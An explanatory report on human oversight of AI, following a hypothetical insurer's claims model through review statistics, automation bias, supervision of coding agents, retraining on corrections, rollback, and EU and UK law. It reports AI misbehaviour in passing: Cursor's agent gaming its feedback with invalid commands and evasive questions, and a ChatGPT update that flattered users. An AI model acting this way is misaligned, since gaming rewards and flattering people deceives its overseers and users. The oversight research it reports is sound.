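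The calculation assumes that adjusters perform equally well on all claims, although the claims that confuse the model may confuse them too. It also gives every error the same weight. If the 300 errors that adjusters catch are wrong refusals, and the 380 they add are small payments that the insurer didn't owe, the review may be worthwhile. For decisions about amounts, c should include only the errors that an adjuster replaces with the right amount, because an adjuster who correctly rejects 400 euros may still choose another wrong amount.

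### What experiments have found

Experiments have found that, on average, people working with AI do better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever is better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores so that results from different tasks can be compared. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two performed better alone.

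The effect of combining people and AI depended largely on which was better at the task alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better, while adding AI raised performance by 0.46 compared with people alone when people were better. In one set of experiments that used the same procedure for several tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the combination 69%. The AI was also right 73% of the time at classifying pictures of birds, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule it, which would mean a high c and a low f in the formula.

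Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The follow-up, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combinations fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, so some errors probably remain. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies.

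Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the insurer's table, in which sending adjusters selected claims works better than having them check every claim. Feedback may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with better combined performance when participants also learned whether their answers were right, and with worse performance when they didn't. The evidence is tentative, but it suggests that the insurer should tell adjusters which of their corrections were wrong.

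Outperforming both the person and the AI is a demanding standard. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list three levels of effective oversight. The easiest is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder, and the hardest is synergy, in which the person and the AI together outperform either alone. An insurer could reasonably settle for handover on its referred claims, as long as it doesn't advertise that it has achieved synergy.

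### Automation bias and a failing model

People often miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. After an error-free start, 12 of the remaining 40 suggestions were wrong, which is probably far more than a hospital would accept, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites another trial, in which 40 clinicians read knee scans and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help.

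People also reject good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research in which radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions. Such underweighting would increase f. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found reports of over-reliance and related biases in 10 of 57 studies that dealt with trust. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted the AI. Telling adjusters to be more sceptical could therefore increase both c and f, and might not reduce errors.

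A reviewer matters most when a model that used to work breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound.

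On the first ten recordings, participants were right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI. The formula implies that they overturned about 9.5% to 21% of the AI's correct recommendations, with the low figure applying if they missed all its errors and the high figure if they caught them all. On the last ten, they were right 58% of the time. They rejected more than half of the wrong recommendations but still did worse than participants who had not yet seen the AI's answer.

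Only six of the 48 reported the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 did.

Schlicker and colleagues hoped that a technique called cognitive forcing would help. Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the recommendation. On the last ten recordings, 52% of this group's answers after seeing the recommendation were right, compared with 65% in the other group. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell, and fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

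The breakdown was unusually fast and complete, and it always came in the same order. Participants also had no patient in front of them and little information beyond the recording. A real fault might be easier to notice with a patient present and more information, or harder to notice if it developed slowly.

The experiment also shows why the choice of comparison matters. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for oversight: doing better than the AI alone, and doing no worse than people alone. On the first ten recordings, participants did no better than the AI alone. On the other 30, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. A hospital could truthfully report that its physicians had improved on the failing AI, even though they would have done better without it.

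Because so few participants noticed the decline, the trial also supports Baum and Laux's suggestion of an independent supervisor who watches overall patterns.

### Two readings of how people supervise coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run software over many steps, provide evidence from outside the laboratory. An agent may ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user can usually switch these requests off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions when they had fewer than 50 sessions of experience, and in over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

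Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which Anthropic interprets as a change in how they supervise it. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This moves experienced users from in the loop to on the loop, and their extra interruptions suggest that they are still watching.

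Mitchell and colleagues offer a bleaker explanation for this kind of behaviour. They describe approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that long use of automation erodes the skills needed for supervision, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, a user who switches off the requests may simply be tired of them, and may no longer know the code well enough to notice a bad action.

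Several studies support the claim that fatigue weakens human review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. The requests can also be uninformative. For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script also approves everything in it. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

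Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. They also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved some kinds of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't, so lack of awareness doesn't seem to explain such approvals.

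Anthropic's figures can't establish whether the person changes the outcome, because an interruption isn't the same as a caught mistake. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users eventually changing the setting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start than those who gave up after ten.

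Anthropic also reports that among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company reads both this fall and the rise in interruptions among its customers as good signs. Both readings could be right, but they show that the number of interventions means little without a count of the mistakes that people missed.

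Mitchell and colleagues don't have that count either. Their position paper draws on research about older automation and chatbots, and on developers' own accounts. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't show how quickly supervision gets worse or whether practice offsets the decline.

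There seems to be good evidence that people tire of approval requests. Whether experienced users who stop answering them catch more or fewer serious mistakes is still an open question. The same person might click through 50 routine requests without reading them and still stop the agent at once when it starts rewriting the wrong part of the program.

### Measurements that separate the two readings

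Mitchell and colleagues list several ways to measure the quality of supervision. The table adapts them to tell fatigue from better-aimed intervention.

| Measurement | Suggests fatigue or lost skill | Suggests better-aimed intervention | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted among real outputs | People catch fewer of them over a shift or over months | People continue to catch the serious ones | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
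| Override rate | It falls although the model is no better | People override less often but are right more often | The rate alone doesn't show who was right |
| Time per review | It falls even for complex cases | It falls for simple cases and rises for complex ones | Skilled people also work faster |
| Requests for more evidence | They stop even when the stakes are high | They concentrate on high-stakes cases | People may open files just to look diligent |
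| Audits of past decisions | More of the overrides turn out to be wrong | Most of the overrides turn out to be right | The auditor may share the reviewers' habits |

Override rates are the easiest figures to collect, but they are easy to misread because they combine corrected errors with correct decisions that were overturned. In the example with the 5% error rate, adjusters overturn the decisions on 6.8% of all claims, of which 3% are errors and 3.8% are correct decisions. Overturning 6.8% of claims at random would produce the same override rate, but the error rate after review would be 11.1% instead of 5.8%.

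An audit can measure e, c and f together. Suppose a senior adjuster reassesses 400 referred claims without seeing the model's proposal or the first adjuster's decision. At 12 minutes each, this takes 80 hours. If the model was wrong on 120 and the first adjuster caught 72 of those errors, c is 60%, plus or minus about nine percentage points. If the first adjuster overturned 11 of the 280 correct proposals, f is about 4%, plus or minus two points. To apply Schlicker and colleagues' second standard, the insurer would also need some adjusters to decide the same claims without seeing the model's proposal.

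Seeded errors are better for tracking changes over time. At three minutes each, ten planted claims a day would take adjusters half an hour, and a month of them would be enough to estimate c to within about seven points. The software has to remove these claims before the insurer pays them or uses them to retrain the model. Seeded errors don't measure f, so the insurer should also plant some claims that the model is known to have decided correctly.

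The same method would work for coding agents. A company could occasionally have an agent in a sealed-off test project propose a command outside its task, such as deleting a folder it has no reason to touch. The company could then measure how often users stop the command before it takes effect, both when they approve each action and when they let the agent run. If experienced users who let the agent run stop these commands as often as those who approve each action, that would support Anthropic's reading.

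Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use them to judge employees instead of improving supervision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed seeded errors with a break, a change of task or more training. A measure can also stop working once people have a reason to aim for it. If the insurer paid a bonus for spending at least three minutes on each claim, adjusters might leave files open without working on them.

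The results can also help the insurer decide which claims to refer. With c at 60% and f at 4%, a yes-or-no check reduces errors only for claims with more than a 6.25% chance of being wrong. If seeded errors showed that c fell to 30% late in the afternoon and f stayed the same, that threshold would rise to about 12%. The insurer could then hold claims between the two thresholds until the next morning.

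## Learning from corrections after release

An adjuster who raises a settlement from 400 euros to 650 corrects only that claim. The model will keep proposing 400 euros for similar roof claims until it is updated with the correction, which takes six steps.

| Step | At the insurer | If the insurer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The software saves the claim, the proposal, the adjuster's sum and the model version | The claimant gets 650, but no example remains to learn from |
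| Check | A senior adjuster reads a sample of the corrections | The model learns the adjusters' slips too |
| Add | The data engineer puts accepted corrections into the training data | Corrections pile up in a log |
| Retrain | The training program adjusts the parameters each month | The model repeats the error |
| Test | The data scientist compares the new version with the old one | Nobody knows whether the update is better |
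| Release | The operations director replaces the old version | The better model never handles a claim |

If the insurer skips recording the corrections, adding them to the training data, retraining the model or releasing the new version, its adjusters still supervise the model, but it doesn't learn from them, however many claims they correct. Without the check or the test, the model still changes, but the insurer can't tell whether it is learning the right things from them.

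*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete loop at Airbnb. Forty support staff answered customers using a language model that suggested two replies. They marked which reply was better, whether they had used it, whether the documents behind it were relevant and what was missing. Each of them did this for about 11 cases a day, and together they covered more than 5,000. Updating the models then took weeks, compared with three months when labels were collected separately.

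The search component found 63.4% of the relevant documents before the pilot and 70.8% after it. Retraining on the separately collected labels had already raised this to 67.0%, so about half of the gain didn't depend on the new procedure. The rest seems to come from a filter that removed 14.3% of the examples before retraining, since the new labels also gave 67.0% without it.

### The errors that reviewers never see

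Suppose the insurer's model is wrong on 2% of the 9,000 claims it settles itself each day. No adjuster sees those 180 errors, so none of them become corrections. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court that detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

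A random audit is the simplest way to find such errors. The insurer picks some of the automatic settlements at random and has adjusters assess them from scratch. An audit of 300 would find about six errors, too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%, or from about 65 errors a day to nearly 390.

| Claims audited | Errors found at a 2% rate | 95% interval | Adjusters' time at 12 minutes each |
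|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 0.7% to 4.3% | 60 hours |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% | 200 hours |
| 3,000 | 60 | 1.5% to 2.6% | 600 hours |

An audit of 300 claims is enough to rule out a very high error rate, such as 10%. It could easily miss a doubling of the error rate, because 12 errors in 300 would give an interval of about 2% to 7%, which overlaps with the first interval. It is even less reliable for detecting rare faults. If one claim in 1,000 involves a particular type of fraud, an audit of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The insurer could instead audit 100 claims a day for 30 days, which would occupy two or three adjusters and give it the 3,000-claim estimate every month.

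Audits are a slow way to collect training examples, since each error found takes ten hours of work. If the model is wrong on 30% of the referred claims, reviewers could find about 90 errors by spending the same 60 hours on those. The audit is more useful for measuring the model's errors and suggesting where to look for more. If two of the six errors involve slate roofs, an adjuster can search for other claims with slate roofs and label those.

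Retraining on the referred claims alone can also make the model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a very small example. In terms of loans, every applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only one group, a tenth of the total, and so sees only that group's repayments. Increasing the model's single parameter raises this group's scores and lowers everyone else's. Retraining on the observed repayments pushes the parameter to the top of its permitted range, whereas training on all applicants would push it to the bottom. The retrained model is then as wrong as it can be about nine applicants in ten, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

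The insurer need not expect anything so extreme, because its model has many parameters and its labels come from uncertain claims rather than accepted ones. But correcting a referred claim can also change the model's proposals for automatic claims, and without an audit the insurer has no data on whether the change improved them.

Valdrighi and colleagues assume the worst about the missing labels, within known limits, and in a lending simulation their method performed nearly as well as retraining on complete data. A lender needs such a method because it can't learn whether a rejected applicant would repay without lending the money. The insurer, by contrast, can get a missing label with 12 minutes of an adjuster's time.

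It can then use the audited claims in training, weighted by how many others they represent. If it audits 300 of a day's 9,000 automatic settlements, each counts 30 times, while a referred claim counts once. This works only if every claim has some chance of selection, a condition that *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) sets for any system that filters its own training data. An audit limited to claims just above the confidence threshold would not meet this condition, because the claims the model is most confident about would have no chance of review.

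### When conditions change

Retraining is mainly a response to drift, a change in the cases or in their right answers since the model was trained. If roofers raise their prices by a fifth in March, last year's settlements become too low. Andersen and Maalej list new slang, new laws and new image resolutions among the changes a deployed model must adapt to.

With a fixed schedule, the insurer could underpay roof claims for a month before the next update. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that retrains when performance falls. A language model analyses suspected fraud, and experts accept its analysis or correct it. Retraining starts when the acceptance rate, averaged over seven days, drops 5% below its previous stable level. Over 90 days the rate fell and recovered twice, settling at 86% and then 87%.

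Those results are good if acceptance measures accuracy, but it may not. When JD.com introduced the system, acceptance rose from 31% under the older software to 82%, and the average review time fell from 15.24 minutes to 3.13. Yet on 1,000 test cases labelled by experts, the older software did slightly better, with an F1 score of 0.88 against 0.86 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases found). The new system writes out its reasoning, whereas the older one filled in templates, so experts may have been accepting clearer explanations as well as correct verdicts. Acceptance would also stay high if experts stopped checking.

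The correction rate on the insurer's referred claims can also mislead because, as *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out, hidden labels can look like a change in the world. If the insurer cut its referrals from 1,000 to the 500 least certain, adjusters would probably correct a larger share of them, even though the incoming claims had not changed. A random sample of all 10,000 claims would not show this false drift.

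A model retrained only on new cases may get worse at other kinds. After a month of floods, for example, it may get worse at hail. In the Airbnb pilot, mixing old and new labels improved the ranking of documents by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones, compared with using new labels alone.

### When the model's errors return as labels

If the insurer added its 9,000 automatic settlements to the training data without anyone confirming them, it would add 180 wrong labels a day and train the model to repeat its own mistakes.

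Adjusters who agree too readily have the same effect on referred claims. In the earlier example, 148 errors remained among the 1,000 referred claims after review. Each becomes a wrong label, and 120 of them are the model's own errors that adjusters approved. Testing the model against these labels also understates its errors, because it appears to be wrong on 208 claims when it was wrong on 300.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a model's suggestions change the labels people choose, using 410 paid annotators. In the main experiment, people labelled 200 quotations from community conversations about health and vaccines, with five people to each quotation and a majority vote. Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, they chose 40% of the labels it had suggested. When they could see the suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, but they did not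 work faster. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the unaided labels and 0.79 when scored against labels made with the suggestions in view.

The participants were crowdworkers on a task where people often disagree, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less easily influenced. A settlement sum is less subjective than the theme of a quotation, but a suggestion could still easily sway someone deciding how much of a stain is old damp. In a more objective labelling task, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found only a weak tendency to under-report the AI's errors, though people who liked AI left more of them uncorrected.

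Testing can't reveal a model's errors if the test labels contain the same errors. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes experiments in which models appeared to perform well even with up to 25% of the test labels wrong. Checking with another AI may not help either. *JABER* (2026) warns that human and AI labellers can agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

The insurer's best protection is to hide the model's proposal on a random share of claims until the adjuster has entered a sum, and to test new versions of the model only on those claims. It should also record where each label came from. *Training in Deployment* (2026) does this for robots, marking every recorded action as the person's or the model's. It would be enough for the insurer to mark each label as "entered unaided", "changed by an adjuster", "confirmed by an adjuster" or "model only", and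 the data engineer could leave the last group out of training.

### Clicks and approvals as feedback

An adjuster's correction contains the right answer, or at least a considered one, which is much more information than a click on a thumbs-down button provides. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, collected 495 such clicks in three months from NVIDIA's internal assistant, which serves more than 30,000 employees. In 26 cases the software had sent the question to the wrong component, in an estimated 16 it had reworded the question badly, and the rest had other causes.

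The developers therefore needed experts' corrections as well as clicks before they could retrain anything. With this data, a model about a tenth the size of the old one matched its 96% accuracy at directing questions, cost less, and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26.

Some developers infer approval from what users do next. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company Cursor retrains its coding agent on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison among live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

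The agent also learned to exploit the feedback. Cursor originally discarded examples containing invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the scoring. A model retrained on the insurer's data could exploit similar gaps, for example if claims that adjusters returned to the customer for more information never counted as errors.

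Mitchell and colleagues argue that weakened oversight of agents can feed back into training. In their account, a tired user approves a plan because its summary is fluent. If developers count that approval as success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next plan harder to examine, so the user's approvals become even less informative. This happens whenever approval doesn't reliably mean the work was checked well, even if no one intends it.

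They call the loop "potential", and the evidence they cite for it is indirect. In one line of research, users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. In another, people gave good ratings to conversations with Anthropic's Claude that had left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. Both suggest that people's approval can reward the wrong behavior, but neither studied people who were supervising agents.

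An April 2025 update to ChatGPT comes closer, because its training did use the approvals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited such behaviour.

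There is good evidence that training on approvals can make a model more agreeable or teach it to game the score. The last part of the argument, that the retrained system then makes its supervisors worse at supervising, has not been tested directly. One could plant known errors before and after each update and see whether users catch fewer of them as the agent's reports become smoother. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to check approvals against independent measures of this kind before relying on those approvals. The insurer could do so by excluding from its training data any confirmations from a session in which the adjuster missed several planted errors.

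### Accepting, reversing and retiring

Someone has to decide whether each new version replaces the old one. *Physical AI* (2026) includes this decision in its formula for the loop in robotics, where a retrained model replaces its predecessor only if it performs better in tests. Both versions have to be tested on the same cases. In *Trace2Policy*, by Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), the system's accuracy at first appeared to drop from 81.1% to 77.3%, but the drop disappeared once they ran every version on the same set of cases.

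One system handles disputes over damaged parcels at a large logistics company. Auditors review every case, and their decisions change a set of written rules rather than a model's parameters. Five similar errors trigger a revision, which takes effect only if it passes a check on past cases. After 22 days, the rules were right on 79.6% of the cases used to develop them, 77.3% of a separate set and 76.8% of the most recent week's cases. Approving every appeal would have been right on 76.6% of the separate set, less than one point lower, but would never have rejected an appeal.

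Zha and colleagues expect that high-confidence cases could gradually bypass the auditors as accuracy improves. Like the insurer, the company would then miss errors in the cases that skip review, so it would need random audits, which it does not need today.

An average error rate can also hide the new errors an update introduces. Suppose the insurer tests a new version on 3,000 audited claims on which the old one made 60 errors. The new version corrects 40 of these but makes 25 new ones, so the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. If 20 of the 25 new errors are wrong refusals, the operations director might reasonably reject the update, because wrong refusals do the most harm.

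OpenAI faced this kind of decision before the April release. Its tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched the model and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when the measurements are good. At Cursor's pace of a release every five hours, nobody could examine each version for long, so much more depends on the tests people choose in advance.

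Reversing an update requires an older version that still works and a person with the authority to restore it. OpenAI completed its release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and changed the model's instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Shukla and colleagues recommend defining a rollback procedure in advance and releasing to a small group first. If the insurer tried each new version on 500 claims a day, a bad update would affect a twentieth of its customers.

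After restoring the old model, the insurer would still have to reopen the claims that the faulty one settled, and it could find them only if it had recorded which version handled each claim. It would also need to check the labels collected while the faulty model was in use, or that model's errors could enter the next round of training.

Retiring a system requires a person in charge and a condition that triggers it. Baum and Laux hold a system's provider responsible for updates until the system is decommissioned, but this doesn't settle when to stop updating it. The insurer could decide to end automatic settlement if, after two further retrainings, the lower end of the monthly audit's interval was still above 3%. In an audit of 3,000 claims, reaching that threshold would take about 110 errors, so an unlucky sample would rarely be the cause. The insurer has too few adjusters to take over all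 10,000 claims at once, so it could begin with the types of claim on which the audit found the most errors.

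## Reading the term in research, law, weapons policy and product claims

An engineer, a data protection lawyer and a defence official could read the same description of the insurer's system and disagree about whether it has a human in the loop. Their fields adopted the phrase for different problems, and official documents have since added conflicting definitions.

### Where the meanings came from

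The oldest use comes from the control of machines. In a control loop, sensors measure what a machine is doing, a controller works out a correction, actuators such as motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the effect. Wilson and colleagues identify a drawing by Thomas Sheridan and colleagues as possibly one of the earliest to show a person in such a loop. It illustrates supervisory control, in which a person monitors and occasionally reprograms a computer that operates a machine, such as an underwater robot, instead of steering the machine directly. The loop is literal because the operator's instruction moves the robot and the sensors send its new position back to the operator.

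Aviation researchers were more concerned with what the person knows. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied people who used an expert system for a navigation task. When the system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, and as Wilson and colleagues point out, they mainly meant a loop of information. A pilot who loses track of what the autopilot is doing can be out of this loop despite having full authority over the controls. By the same standard, the insurer's supervisor is out of the loop for any payment they haven't looked at, even during the 24 hours when they could stop it.

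The debate over weapons mainly concerned who authorises the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three kinds. A human-in-the-loop weapon delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires without any human input. Baum and Laux's causal test generalises these definitions.

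Human Rights Watch also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. It classed C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, as automatic rather than fully autonomous, but noted doubts about how well people could supervise such systems. A US Army publication described an operator who certifies each target, which would put the operator in the loop. The military analyst Peter W. Singer described an operator with only a veto and half a second to use it. A sentry robot that South Korea was testing on its northern border needed a human command to fire, but reportedly also had an automatic mode, so its label depended on which mode was in use.

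Machine learning added the person who supplies labels and corrections. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the user of an AI agent now combines the roles from all three traditions, having to prevent accidents as a pilot does and authorise serious actions as a weapons operator does, while giving responses that may also train the next model. Mitchell and colleagues define "human in the loop" to cover giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data. This range of meanings helps explain how a product claim can be true but misleading. A vendor may use the phrase for people who label data, while the customer imagines someone with a weapons operator's authority.

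### The European Union's definitions of 2019

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that defined three forms of oversight. The group described one of them, human-in-the-loop, as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". On the same day, the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) repeated the definition but left out the words "capability for". Both texts add that such intervention is often neither possible nor desirable.

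The missing words matter for the insurer's 9,000 automatic claims. If the supervisor can stop any payment, the capability to intervene exists in every decision cycle, so the whole system arguably counts as human-in-the-loop under the guidelines' wording, even if the supervisor never stops a payment. Under the Commission's wording, a person would have to intervene in all 10,000 decisions a day for the system to qualify.

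The expert group used "human-on-the-loop" to mean the capability to intervene during the design cycle and to monitor the system in operation. This reverses the lifecycle sense of the terms. Under the lifecycle sense, the data engineer who chooses which old claims to train on is "in the loop", but under the EU definition the same engineer is "on the loop".

The third form, "human-in-command", is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it. At the insurer, the operations director or the board would have this role. The term is useful because the other definitions have no name for the person who can decide against having a model, but it can also exaggerate that person's power. The insurer's director has the authority to switch the model off but too few adjusters to take over its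 work.

Later restatements have changed the definitions further. Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says the expert group takes human-in-the-loop to mean intervention "at every stage of the AI lifecycle", although the group's definition was about individual decisions. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), keeps the group's three names but describes the human in the loop as someone who validates or corrects the AI's suggestion before anything happens. A contract that promised "human-in-the-loop oversight as defined by the EU" could mean at least four things, so the parties would do better to copy out the wording they intend.

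### Article 22 of the GDPR

Unlike the expert group's guidelines, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is binding. Its Article 22, which does not use the word "loop", gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

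Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document for organisations that use automated decisions, takes it to mean without meaningful human intervention. The European regulators' guidelines on Article 22 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and they do not accept token gestures. An adjuster who reassesses a referred claim would meet this standard, but one who clicks "confirm" after five seconds probably would not. The supervisor never opens most of the 9,000 automatic settlements, so those are solely automated. A refusal that leaves a family under a leaking roof probably affects them enough for Article 22 to apply, but full payment for a broken window probably doesn't.

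Under Article 22, a claimant whose case the insurer's model settled can demand that a person look at it, if the decision affects them seriously enough. The article gives no such right to claimants whose cases went to an adjuster, because a person has already been involved. This disadvantages claimants most when the adjuster barely looked at the case but the insurer treats that review as a human decision.

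Wilson and colleagues warn that most AI systems will fall outside these protections because a person plays some part in them. They overstate the problem by including the whole right of access under Article 15, since people can ask for their own data whether a person or a machine made the decision. Only that article's clause on the logic behind automated decisions is tied to Article 22.

Article 22's reach also depends on which step counts as the decision. Crootof and colleagues, writing in early 2023, drew on work by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale to argue that it covered only the last step, so it could miss an automated system that shaped a later human decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. The Court held that calculating the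 score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could avoid explaining the score by calling it mere preparation, and the lender usually would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment could matter for the insurer's 1,000 referred claims. If adjusters accepted 99% of the model's proposals, a claimant could argue that the proposal was the real decision, and the override figures the insurer collects to check quality could become evidence. SCHUFA involved two separate organisations, however, so it does not settle how the rule applies when one company runs both steps.

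The concern also extends beyond solely automated decisions. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, covers systems with "limited or no human intervention".

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act allows most solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards such as the right to human intervention, whereas EU law starts from a right not to be subject to them. Neither law sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so "meaningful" remains open to argument.

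### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each output. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that the Act's preamble takes the principle of human oversight from the 2019 expert group, but Article 14 does not use the group's terms, such as "human-in-the-loop".

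Baum and Laux therefore see Articles 14 and 22 as concerning different kinds of human involvement. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop, while Article 14 generally requires someone on the loop who is prepared to intervene. An organisation can satisfy one without the other. An adjuster who carefully assesses every refusal could keep the insurer outside Article 22, but would not meet Article 14's standard without a way to notice that the model had started to fail. A well-equipped supervisor of automatic payments might meet Article 14's standard, but the payments would still be solely automated under Article 22.

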